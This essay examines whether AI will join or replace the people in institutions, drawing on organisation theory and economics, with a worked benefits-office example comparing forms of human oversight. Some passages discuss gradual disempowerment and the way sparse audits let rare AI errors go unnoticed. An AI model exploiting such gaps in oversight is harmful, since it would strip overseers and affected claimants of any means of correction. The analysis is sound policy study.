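# Will AI join human institutions or replace the people in them, and who controls the result?

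## What does it mean for AI to be part of an organisation?

Institutions such as firms, ministries, courts and markets are lasting arrangements of roles, rules and records through which many people act together. An institution takes in information, turns it into decisions and acts on them. People have always done most of that work, with help from paper files, printed rules and, since the mid-twentieth century, computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of it. AI systems score applications for loans and welfare, assign shifts to drivers, and draft letters, contracts and computer code. Unlike systems that only answer questions, AI agents pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as a web browser.

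Some people who study this change expect integration, in which AI takes on work inside an institution while people keep roles that affect what the institution does. Others expect replacement, in which AI takes over a role so fully that no person's judgement affects its outcome. The most worried among them warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over economies and states without a takeover, as AI replaces the human work those systems depended on. A hybrid organisation is one in which people and AI systems both do work that shapes its decisions, and many organisations already fit that description. Knowing why organisations needed so many people to handle information helps in judging where they are heading.

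### Why organisations process information

In the mid-1930s, Herbert Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two department heads seemed to agree on the aims but kept quarrelling over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook method was to compare what the last dollar bought in each use and move money until the two were equal. In his Nobel lecture in economics, Simon (1978) explained that the officials could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of either bought. Each official fell back on a smaller goal that he could see. One thought of a playground as green space in a grey city, while the other thought of it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

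Simon generalised from such cases. The classical model of rational choice requires decision makers to know every alternative, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how they value those consequences, and compare them all on one scale. Real people can't fully meet any of these requirements, a limitation Simon called bounded rationality. They cope by satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option they find that meets that standard. The standard rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. People also replace abstract goals with tangible ones, and divide decisions among specialists whom they link through communication and authority. Simon described large organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities" because they do all of this at once.

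Formulas and computers have long been part of how organisations make decisions. In 1960 Simon and three colleagues published a method for setting production and employment in a factory with uneven orders. A manager who used it handed part of the decision to a procedure. The exact problem often took too much computation to solve, so they assumed that all the cost functions were quadratic. Under that assumption, the best decision rule is linear and needs only the expected value of future sales, not their full probability distribution. The rule is optimal for the simplified problem but only satisfactory in a real factory.

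Most procedures in an organisation are simple routines. In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) called these "performance programs", which a familiar signal sets off with little fresh thought. Their examples of such signals include the alarm in a fire station and the arrival of a relief applicant at a social worker's desk. The idea has been influential. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Influence of March and Simon's Organizations*, Anderson and Lemken examined 1,400 management articles and found that cognitive limits and routines account for half of the contexts in which authors have cited the book since 1990. Routines matter for AI because writing one down in full is much of the work of automating it.

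Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) built on Simon to explain why the form of an organisation varies with the uncertainty of its work. Where staff can predict their tasks, rules and a hierarchy are enough, and managers handle the occasional exception. As uncertainty grows, there are more exceptions than managers can handle. The organisation can then reduce its need for information, for instance by keeping spare time and stock, or it can process more information, through better information systems and direct contact between departments. In these terms, AI is an investment in the capacity to process information.

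More capacity does not help with everything, though. *A Proposed Integration Among Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* distinguishes uncertainty, where information is missing, from equivocality, where the same facts support conflicting readings. A missing payslip creates uncertainty. Whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple may stay unclear even after every document has arrived, and someone then has to decide what "living as a couple" means.

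In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a colleague's unused skill. Individuals each hold pieces of this knowledge, which are incomplete and often contradictory. A central office that works from statistics cannot recover it, because statisticians group together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision. That person still needs some information from elsewhere, which prices supply. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know whether a mine closed or a new use appeared.

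Hayek's objection is weaker against AI than against statistics, because AI can read whole letters and case notes, while a planner saw only totals. The objection still holds for anything nobody has recorded, such as a clerk's knowledge that the local cannery lays people off every August.

### Thinking spread over people and instruments

Simon and Galbraith wrote about organisations in general, but the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched one small team at work on the bridge of a US Navy ship. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treated the whole navigation team and its tools as a single "cognitive and computational system", an approach called distributed cognition.

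Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* sets out the team's central task, the fix cycle, step by step. Near land, about five people had to plot the ship's position every few minutes. Two bearing takers each pointed a telescopic sight at a landmark, read off its direction and reported it by telephone to a recorder, who wrote it in a log. A plotter then drew the two lines of sight on the chart, and the ship was where they crossed. Each person's step is trivial, but the steps done in the right order compute the ship's position.

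Hutchins concluded that a person working with a tool has radically different abilities from the person alone. He also concluded that a group has properties, good or bad, that nobody could predict from its members. In his computer simulations, for example, more communication did not always make a group perform better. Both lessons apply to AI, so someone who tests only an AI system or only a clerk learns little about the office that combines them.

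Critics accept only part of Hutchins's view. As Blomberg reports, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa grant that such a team computes but hold that cognition proper happens in brains, and Robert Rupert sees nothing to gain from calling the team a cognitive system. Other writers go further than Hutchins and call institutions themselves artificial intelligences. This section needs only the weaker claim that a team computes. If a decision comes out of a chain of small steps, we can ask whether a person or a machine does each step.

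The chain also explains why machines can enter an organisation piece by piece. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026), which an AI system drafted under Waites's direction, retells Simon's 1962 parable of two watchmakers, whose watches each have a thousand parts. One assembles each watch in a single run and starts again after any interruption, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, a run of a thousand parts succeeds about four times in 100,000 attempts and a run of ten about nine times in ten, so the second watchmaker works roughly four thousand times faster. Organisations likewise consist of units that deal with one another through narrow channels, such as a form or a monthly report. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes the economist Masahiko Aoki's model of the firm along these lines, and in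 Harré's reading a module may be a department, an algorithm or a mixture of people and AI. If a machine starts to fill in the form, the neighbouring units need not change much.

### Replacement at three levels

"Will AI replace people?" has different answers for a task, a job and a whole organisation.

Harré summarises a division that the economist Daron Acemoglu uses: AI can take over a task, make people more productive at it, or create new tasks. AI that replaces people in a task can still be integrated into a job or an organisation. Suppose a benefits office uses software that reads payslips and enters the figures without any human check. The software has replaced people in that task. A clerk who used to type the figures, and who still interviews claimants and decides their cases, has kept her job in a changed form, so the AI is integrated into her job. A colleague who only typed has lost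 his job, while the office goes on making decisions through its remaining staff, so the AI has replaced his job but is integrated into the organisation. An office might even run with no human judgement in it and still answer to a ministry, a court and a parliament full of people.

An organisation's payroll and organisation chart don't show whether AI has replaced the people in it. A clerk who approves whatever the screen shows, and whose opinion never alters a case, is still an employee, but AI has replaced her in the decision. Replacement also doesn't have to progress from tasks to jobs to whole organisations. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) reports a model in which growing AI competence first makes firms smaller and changes their mix of people and machines. If AI systems later become good enough at coordination, larger firms dominated by AI may take over. A firm that loses its customers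 to such a competitor can close without having automated any of its own jobs.

Changes at one level also affect the next. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* describes how sailors on Hutchins's ship moved up through harder and more responsible positions, which prepared them to supervise the people below. A satellite receiver that displayed the ship's position could take over the bearing takers' task without changing the senior navigator's job, but it would also remove the work that taught future senior navigators to notice a bad bearing.

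### A benefits office in four forms

Imagine a public office that decides 10,000 benefit claims a month. It can combine clerks and software in four ways. In all four, a refused claimant may appeal to a tribunal outside the office, so the last column of the table covers only people inside the office.

| Form | What the software does | What people do | Who in the office can change an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
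| Advice | Recommends an answer on each claim | A clerk decides every claim | The clerk, on every claim |
| Review | Decides every claim | A clerk looks at each decision before it takes effect | The clerk, by overturning the decision in time |
| Sample audit | Decides every claim, with immediate effect | Clerks check a sample afterwards | Clerks, for claims in the sample; managers, by changing the rules |
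| Rule-setting | Decides every claim and writes the rules it applies | Clerks check a sample against those rules; managers choose the overall target | Clerks, where the software broke its own rule; managers, by changing the target or switching the system off |

In the advice form, called decision support, software gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation, and the person decides. At twenty minutes per claim, the work takes about 3,300 hours a month and needs about 22 full-time clerks.

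The review form nominally gives clerks the same reach, since a person still looks at each claim, but their influence depends on how much time they have. If managers allow three minutes a claim, the work takes 500 hours, which three or four clerks can cover. A clerk may not be able to find a reason to disagree in three minutes, though. She keeps formal authority, the right to decide, but may lose real authority, the effective influence over what is decided. *AI Behavioral Science* describes a similar arrangement in self-driving cars, where the human takes over only as a last resort, in rare and dangerous moments.

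When clerks audit only a sample of claims, most of the software's decisions go unchecked. Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 100 wrong, and clerks check 2% of the total, or 200. They will find about two of the errors. The other 98 stand unless the claimants appeal or someone traces the fault and reopens the old files. An audit of this size is still quite good at revealing a common fault, with about an 87% chance of catching at least one of the 100 errors. For a fault that affects only ten claimants a month, the chance drops to about 18%. Faults that affect small groups with unusual circumstances are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed.

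When software sets rules, it determines the standard for judging cases as well as the outcome of each one. Parliament may require claimants to show "sufficient evidence" of their income, but the software determines what counts as sufficient and revises that standard as results come in. An auditor can confirm that the software applied its standard faithfully, but she has no independent basis for judging whether the standard is fair unless managers or a court give her one. The largest choice left to people inside the office is the software's target. A target of "fewest overpayments" will produce different rules from "fewest eligible people refused".

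### Control, oversight and accountability

Control is the ability to set a system's goals and to correct or stop it. Oversight, one means of control, is watching and checking what the system does, with the power to intervene. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences.

Managers have long controlled staff in different ways from those they can use with software. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) summarises Simon's account of that control as training, loyalty and authority. In Simon's analysis, the employee sets the limits of authority. She lets the employer direct her behaviour within a "zone of indifference or acceptance", and she may refuse an order outside it. A clerk told to reject every claim from one district might refuse, or telephone a journalist. An office that replaces its clerks with software loses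 that check unless it builds another.

An office can have accountability without oversight or control. Suppose the benefits office uses the sample-audit form and rents its software from a supplier. The contract allows only the supplier to alter or stop the program. The director has cancelled the audit to save money. An update then makes the software refuse people with irregular earnings. The office is still accountable, because the director must by law explain each refusal to the tribunal and pay what the office owes. But it has no oversight, because nobody is checking the decisions, and no control, because nobody there can change the program.

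If the director restores the audit, her clerks can reverse the bad refusals they find. The office then has oversight of individual cases, but the program keeps refusing the same kind of claimant. The supplier still controls the program's aims and owes claimants no explanation. If the office buys the program outright, it gains full control, because its own staff can rewrite or stop the program. But if parliament abolishes the right of appeal and the director's duty to report in the same year, no claimant can make anyone in the office answer for how it uses the program.

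## Why might AI join human institutions rather than replace them?

Software alone does not determine how much people still decide, since four versions of the same benefits office can run the same software. Several writers nevertheless expect AI to become a working part of human institutions, as writing, printed forms and computers did. Some reason from what AI is, some from the history of intelligence, and some from how slowly organisations change. Their arguments are fairly strong on whether institutions will survive but weaker on whether people will keep roles that affect what those institutions do, which integration also requires.

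### A newcomer among older systems

No single mind can set the price of wheat or process a million tax returns, so people invented markets and bureaucracies to do it. Danzig (2022), a former US Navy Secretary, groups AI with them in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* and points to two features that all three share. They reduce the world to narrow, standard inputs, such as prices, boxes on a form or pixels. They then find patterns in those inputs without any theory of causes, as someone might learn that rain follows a falling barometer without knowing why. A market prices a Rembrandt the same way as a tonne of wheat, a junior official checks a claim against a rule, and deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, fits a mathematical function to data.

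If AI resembles markets and bureaucracies, it is less alien than it seems. It enters what Danzig calls an ecosystem, where markets and bureaucracies already hold power, exchange data and constrain one another. The three can also be combined, as in Uber, which uses a market for rides, a corporate bureaucracy and software that processes customers' ratings. Danzig therefore expects the most pressing problems to come from how companies and governments use AI rather than from AI acting alone.

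Danzig's best evidence for this is that AI depends on data. Markets get information by paying people to reveal it, and bureaucracies get it by ordering people to supply it. AI developers have mostly had to simulate data or gather what others had already collected. Translation software, for example, learned from documents the European Union had published in several languages. Facts about people also go out of date, so developers need a continuing supply. He thinks even a superintelligent machine would be powerless without information.

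Danzig expects machines, and whoever controls them, to become less dependent on markets and bureaucracies as other sources of data grow. Phones, cars, cameras and payment systems now produce usable data as a by-product, and simulated worlds may one day supply much of the rest. The change may be smaller than it sounds for institutions, because a company or a state usually owns the cameras, but it is larger for their staff, because cameras collect data without a clerk filling in a form.

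Danzig asks "why use humans at all?" if a machine can match an official, since people designed bureaucracies to keep personal quirks out of decisions. He asks the same about markets, and reports that machines already initiate about three quarters of American stock trading. He answers that people may value bureaucracies for their humanness, and that bureaucracies are the most likely tools for controlling machines. Markets benefit from the many buyers and sellers who gather local information, much as Hayek argued. Danzig adds that people can look around and reconsider where they are going, while machines are like blinkered horses that pull a load straight ahead. Requiring both a person and a machine for a decision also means an attacker has to deceive both.

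The reasons that rest on what machines cannot do have become less convincing since 2022. Danzig wrote that deep learning takes in data only in limited formats and has no grasp of causes, but AI systems can now read a claimant's whole letter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, lists recent achievements of AI systems, including generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and moving a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Whatever goes on inside such systems, they no longer closely resemble a junior official matching boxes to rules.

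Other parts of Danzig's answer do not depend on people being more capable than machines. A claimant may want a person to hear her appeal even if a machine would reach the same verdict. But this preference keeps people in their roles only where somebody wants them there and can insist on it.

Danzig's own historical comparison also suggests that AI could displace existing institutions. He writes that machine intelligence threatens markets and bureaucracies as they once threatened feudal systems, which they eventually displaced. He still thinks markets, bureaucracies and machine intelligence can coexist. Even if they do, it is unclear how many people each would include.

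### Are corporations already superintelligent?

The computer scientist Daniel Hillis thinks people have lived with powerful artificial minds for a long time. In *Emergences*, a discussion among scientists, Hillis (2019) described corporations and nation states as "hybrids of technology and people" with goals of their own. He meant that a corporation does not reliably serve its founders, shareholders, employees or customers. He gave the example of Facebook, where he said nobody decided to help conspiracy groups form, but the business model had that effect.

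Hillis also argued that no individual can control such an organisation. He relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, which he took to mean that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. A chief executive has far fewer than a company with 100,000 staff and their computers. Hillis concluded that the familiar worry about superintelligent machines with their own goals has already begun to come true, and that people should practise on corporations. In an earlier essay, *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) wrote that organisations serve people imperfectly but billions could not eat without them. He expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so".

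Ashby's law supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hillis drew from it. The law makes it very hard for a person to steer everything a company does, but a person may need to control only a few things. A director can stop a program with one switch, even though getting it to decide every claim well takes much more.

In the same discussion, the psychologist Alison Gopnik questioned whether the organisations' goals conflict with people's. Since industrialisation, she said, people have on average become healthier and better able to get what they want. Hillis answered that the issue was the balance of power, and that technology had done more to help large corporations coordinate than to help individuals influence them. Neither offered a measurement of that balance. Gopnik's evidence also comes from a period in which corporations and states could not run without large numbers of people, so it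 cannot show how people would fare if that changed.

An organisation can be a hybrid even if it matters little who its people are. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reminded Hillis that the East India Company's clerks wrote and calculated in a uniform way so that one could replace another anywhere in its operations. In Hillis's more recent example, employees could once decide not to apply a company policy because it was senseless or unkind. Now the policy is in the software, and they often cannot help a customer even if they want to. On his account, software is taking away the room to refuse that Simon described.

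Whether a corporation is superintelligent depends on the kind of superintelligence. AISafety.info, an educational website about AI risk, applies a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A speed superintelligence would think as people do, only much faster. Corporations don't qualify, since no number of programmers can write an operating system in one minute. A quality superintelligence would have better thoughts, rather than quicker or more numerous ones. Corporations don't qualify here either, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did.

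A collective superintelligence gets its power from many minds working together. Corporations are closer to this than to other kinds of superintelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be divided into pieces that one person can handle. But Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups.

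Genewein and colleagues use large organisations as the benchmark for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, whereas ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times faster. The human group may rely on its best member instead of the whole group, so a physics team that included someone like Einstein could rely on him alone.

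By this definition, an ASI is roughly something that outperforms corporations, which makes Hillis's comparison less reassuring. People have centuries of experience with organisations and can restrain them somewhat through courts, elections and strikes. They have no experience with anything that outperforms the largest organisations at nearly everything, and these restraints themselves depend on organisations, which an ASI could also outperform.

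The DeepMind group also considers a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", which gives replacement a precise meaning. It compares P(A), how well an AI system performs alone, with P(A + H), how well it performs together with a large group of people. People add something as long as P(A + H) is greater than P(A), and are obsolete once the two are virtually equal.

Genewein and colleagues decline to use this definition, partly because it is harder to meet and partly because it invites a misunderstanding. They argue that even if people could add no thinking to such a system, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. They may be right, but that role is much smaller than the one most defenders of integration have in mind. In the benefits office, the manager who chooses the target would still be needed, but none of the 22 clerks would be.

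### Knowledge that came from other people

Another argument for integration is that today's AI is not the kind of thing that could replace an official as an independent agent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large models, such as those behind chatbots, with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in contact with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

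Prices, election results and national income figures are useful because they compress a mass of detail into something people can act on, but they can mislead because compression loses information. Farrell and colleagues recall that before the 2008 crisis, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing. A large model compresses culture in a similar way. It tends to be most accurate about what was common in its training data and least accurate about what was rare, so it may misjudge a claimant with unusual circumstances.

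People remain essential in this account because they supply what the technology passes on. They perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals. Markets and models organise the results, but the four writers argue that without people there would be nothing to organise. A later essay in the same line of work, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

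The March 2025 *Science* article concedes that an artificial system could in principle acquire the abilities it attributes only to people, and says only that existing systems were very far from doing so. Companies have since built agents that use large models to take actions and respond to the results. An agent can fill a role without motives of its own, as long as it does what the role requires when somebody starts it.

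Even if large models are wholly cultural technologies, the people who supply their knowledge may still lose their jobs. Suppose a ministry trains a model on the letters that a thousand clerks wrote over twenty years, and then dismisses the clerks. The model still depends on human knowledge, but that knowledge now comes from an archive. Farrell and colleagues themselves note that earlier technologies displaced whole occupations, including that of the "computer", a person who did calculations for a living.

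AI's need for people therefore depends a good deal on how soon an archive goes out of date and whether AI can produce its own replacement for it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. They report that training on a model's own output can degrade today's systems, but leave open whether more capable ones could learn from simulations and from acting in the world. The answer may differ by field. Software can check a formal mathematical proof without asking anyone, but it can't check in the same way whether a new benefit rule treats carers fairly, because people have to say what they count as fair, and they change their minds. This leaves a lasting need for people's judgements, though an office could collect them by survey without employing anyone who makes them.

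### A society of minds, with or without people

The sociologist James Evans, one of the four *Science* writers, later made a bolder forecast with two colleagues from Google. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social life, and it rejects the idea that AI will culminate in a single giant mind. Among primates, intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.

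They conclude that the next leap will also be social and will mix people with machines. One person may direct many AI agents, one AI may serve many people, and the same individual may belong to several such groups in a day.

Evans and colleagues base their claim that AI is social partly on how models reason. Evans and Agüera y Arcas had earlier studied two reasoning models with others, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often read like a debate in which different points of view question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems also changed, and Evans and colleagues think the pattern is one cause of the models' success. They add that models become more conversational when developers reward them only for correct answers.

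If that finding holds, it undermines the forecast that people will belong to the next collective, because the debate inside a reasoning model is a collective with no human members. Even if intelligence is social and the next great advance therefore comes from many minds rather than one, none of them has to be human. To conclude that people will be included, one would have to show that they contribute something that additional AI agents could not.

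The history of human institutions doesn't show that they will keep employing people once AI can do the work, because they employed people when nothing else could do it. A Sumerian grain office employed scribes because nothing else could write. Once machines could calculate, the institutions that had employed human computers used machines instead.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that many AGI systems could together form an ASI, for instance as a fully automated corporation. Developers can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned, run the copies in parallel and stop them when demand falls. The copies can share experience far faster than people can talk. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can listen to only a few others, but an AI chief executive might communicate directly with every member of the organisation. Each human employee in such a company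 could contribute useful thinking but also slow communication down.

Even here, diversity is a respectable reason to keep people. The DeepMind group says that human groups gain intelligence by working in parallel and by combining different specialisms. Copies of one model can do plenty of parallel work, but they may share the same blind spots. The group calls it an open research question whether such a uniform collective can gain much from working together. If it can't, people could help by noticing what the copies all miss. But a firm might get some of the same benefit from several unrelated models, so diversity is a reason to keep people only to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of every AI system the firm could use instead.

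Evans and colleagues state that "humans remain in the loop", but give no reason why they must. Their account of institutions suggests otherwise. They say that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever occupies them. If only the role matters, an AI that can fill it is as good as a person. They also expect the future society to contain eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents. Even with one trillion agents, people would make up less than 1% of the members. A small minority can still hold power, as a company's owners do over its staff, but it needs rights that others respect, not just a place in the network.

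### If institutions change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and that such technologies can still have large effects. Their argument does not rely on a theory of collective intelligence. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Aalborg University's summary for students says the essay claims that AI's impact will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

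The argument separates what AI can do from what organisations do with it. Narayanan's slides on the essay describe four stages: invention, products, early adoption and adaptation. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes when people reorganise what they do around the technology. The stages run on different timescales. A model's high test score does not show that any product built on it is useful.

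In the benefits office, for example, a model that can read payslips may exist for years before a supplier turns it into a claims system. A few offices then try it, and the ministry may have to rewrite job descriptions, contracts and appeal procedures before the rest can follow. At each stage somebody can refuse the system or demand changes. Slow adoption helps people keep control because it gives them time to find faults while the old way of working is still available.

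Cheap AI would weaken the case for expecting AI to join human institutions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best systems stopped improving, almost any organisation could afford work that only the richest can buy now. Genewein and colleagues allow that AI may still turn out to be a normal technology, and cost is only one of the things that slow adoption. However cheap AI becomes, an existing institution still has to rewrite its procedures, such as those for appeals. But a new firm has no old procedures to rewrite, and it can take an older firm's customers before that firm adapts.

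We also can't tell from the pace of a change how it will end. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who dated the painful birth of the market system from the thirteenth century until well into the nineteenth. Feudal society did not survive that transition, even though it took some six hundred years. People who adapt gradually to AI may use the time to secure a role for themselves, or they may hand over one decision after another too slowly for anyone to become alarmed.

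In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a division of labour between people and advanced AI, but they exclude superintelligent AI, which they regard as incoherent in its usual form. The DeepMind definition attempts a coherent version by comparing a system with groups of experts on particular problems rather than with a vague idea of a supreme mind. People may never build such a system. If they did, the paper's forecast would not cover it, and its claim that existing institutions will keep control would need other support.

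### Will people remain, or should they?

Several of these writers move between predicting that people will stay in institutions and recommending that they should, but these claims need different support. To support the prediction, a writer has to identify something that would keep people in place whether or not anyone intends it, such as a skill that machines lack. The recommendation needs a reason to want people there and somebody with the power to act on it.

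Evans and colleagues move within a paragraph from saying that people remain in the loop to citing the founders of the United States, who held that power must check power. That principle is a reason to build checks, but it doesn't show that anyone will. The checks they describe also need not involve many people. In one example, an AI system at a labour department audits a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and the only people involved might be those who set the auditing system's aims. They contrast this with a financial regulator that sends business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-assisted trading, an approach they expect to fail.

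Farrell and colleagues list institutions that softened the effects of earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. They say all of these needed sustained work by people inside and outside the industries concerned. Danzig expects crises to lead to regulation of AI, as the crash of 1929 led to a regulator for the American stock market, but he warns that machines spread faster than people can agree on rules for them. So whether people keep their place in institutions depends partly on how hard they try to keep it, and they have less reason to try if they assume the outcome is settled.

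A law could require an official to review and sign every refusal of benefits, even if software could decide just as well on its own. The benefits office would then have to employ officials, though the law alone could not ensure that their review influenced the decisions. Without such a law, a manager with a fixed budget would ask whether the officials' work was worth their wages.

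## When does it pay an organisation to keep people?

A manager with a fixed budget weighs each employee's wage against what the organisation would lose without that employee. AI changes this comparison by offering another way to get the work done and by altering how much the person's remaining work is worth. Economists have modelled this choice for firms that want to keep costs down. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how tasks depend on each other.

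### One weak link

In many jobs, one bad step spoils the whole result, so counting the tasks AI can do is an unreliable way to forecast job losses, though it is the quickest. This method predicts that if AI can do 80% of the tasks in a job, 80% of the work will disappear. That is right only if the value of each task doesn't depend on how well somebody does the others.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work of this kind. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, making a product takes n tasks. Each task has a quality q, the share of the product's full value expected to remain after a worker does the task. A worker with a q of 0.9 might do the task perfectly nine times in ten and ruin the product the tenth time. Apart from terms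 for capital and scale, expected output is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. A firm can't make up for low quality by hiring more workers, such as two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

Suppose a benefits office handles each claim in ten tasks, all done at a quality of 0.9. It then achieves 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of the possible value. If AI takes over nine of the tasks and does them at 0.99, while a clerk still interviews claimants at 0.9, the result rises to 0.82. Training that raises the clerk's quality by 0.05 would have added about 0.019 before the change but now adds about 0.046, or 2.4 times as much. Kremer found the same effect among human colleagues, with the firms that have the best staff in every other post bidding the most for a good person in the last one.

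The same multiplication can give the firm a reason to replace the clerk. If AI could also do the interviews at 0.99, the result would rise from 0.82 to 0.90. For a product worth £1,000, keeping the clerk would cost the firm £82 in lost quality, on top of the wage. Kremer noted that a worker whose skill doesn't match the rest of the team might even be worth a negative wage. O-ring production therefore protects a person's job only while no machine can do the remaining task as well as they can.

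*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. A worker has a fixed number of hours, so when a machine takes some of her tasks she can spend longer on the rest, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas works through a version where quality rises in proportion to the hours spent. If a machine takes five of a worker's ten tasks, she can spend twice as long on each of the other five, which doubles their quality. Output then rises as long as the machine's quality is more than half of what hers was. A firm can therefore gain from a machine that is worse than the worker at every task it takes over, and her pay can rise too. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, measures of job risk that add up tasks one by one overstate how many people AI will displace.

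The size of the focus effect depends on how rushed people were to begin with. If quality can't exceed 1, a clerk whose interviews already score 0.9 can improve by at most a ninth, however many hours she gains. A clerk who has only three minutes to review a claim could improve much more.

Even if each worker becomes more valuable, the firm may need fewer of them. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, and lower prices barely increase sales, the firm dismisses nine. If customers buy far more because prices fall, it may hire instead. A benefits office is closer to the first case, because the number of claims depends mostly on the law and the economy.

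### The cost of waiting for people

People also take time, which the O-ring calculation leaves out. In a 100-hour process, for example, people might spend ten hours on steps that the AI must wait for. The table shows what happens as the AI gets faster at the other 90 hours of work, and what would happen if it also took over the people's ten.

| Speed of AI compared with the old process | Total time with people | Overall gain in speed | Total time without people |
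|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 19 hours | 5.3 times | 10 hours |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times | 1 hour |
| 1,000 times faster | 10.1 hours | 9.9 times | 6 minutes |

As long as people keep their ten hours of work, the process can never run more than ten times faster, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Removing the people saves nine of the 19 hours with slow AI and nearly all the remaining time with very fast AI, so faster AI gives the firm a stronger reason to remove them.

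How much this matters depends on how much harm a delay does. A claimant may not mind whether a decision takes one hour or eleven, but a firm that writes software to order could lose customers to a competitor that delivers the same day. The limit applies only where the rest of the process has to wait. Clerks who audit a sample of decisions afterwards do not slow anything down, so they are cheaper to keep than clerks who approve each decision first, but they prevent fewer mistakes.

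The cost of introducing AI is also easier to justify when it replaces the last person in a process. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If a worker still does nineteen other tasks, the firm must keep employing someone, but if this is the last task, the investment eliminates the whole wage bill for that job. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who can use AI for many of their tasks but still have several others to do.

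Together with the O-ring effect, this suggests that someone's pay could peak shortly before their job ends. As AI takes over the surrounding tasks, the remaining human task becomes more valuable and the person who does it may earn more, which increases what the firm would save by automating that task too. Gans partly concedes this in his essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, where he writes that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more while the firm has a better alternative.

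Firms may even use AI for work that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person has to check the AI's work, but when AI does several steps in a row, one check at the end covers the whole chain. Giving a middle step to a person breaks the chain and adds another check.

Suppose the benefits software reads a claimant's documents, works out the claimant's income and drafts the decision. A clerk takes five minutes to check its work, whether it has done one step or all three, and the software starts again whenever she finds a fault. It succeeds 95% of the time at reading and at drafting, but only 70% of the time at working out income. Checking that step alone would take about seven minutes on average, so a clerk who can work out the income in six minutes would save time by doing it herself. But she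 must then check the reading and the drafting separately, and each claim takes 16.5 minutes of her time. If the software does all three steps in one run, it succeeds 63% of the time and needs about eight minutes of checking. The office therefore saves about half the clerk's time by having the software work out income too, even though she is better at that step.

The saving is real only if the final check catches a wrong income figure as reliably as a separate check would. Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check takes no more effort when the chain is longer, which is plausible for a short report but less so for a long file. They also tested the model's predictions on descriptions of business processes and on data about how people use AI. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were more likely to be done by AI themselves. This fits the model but does not show how often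 firms give AI a step that a person would do better.

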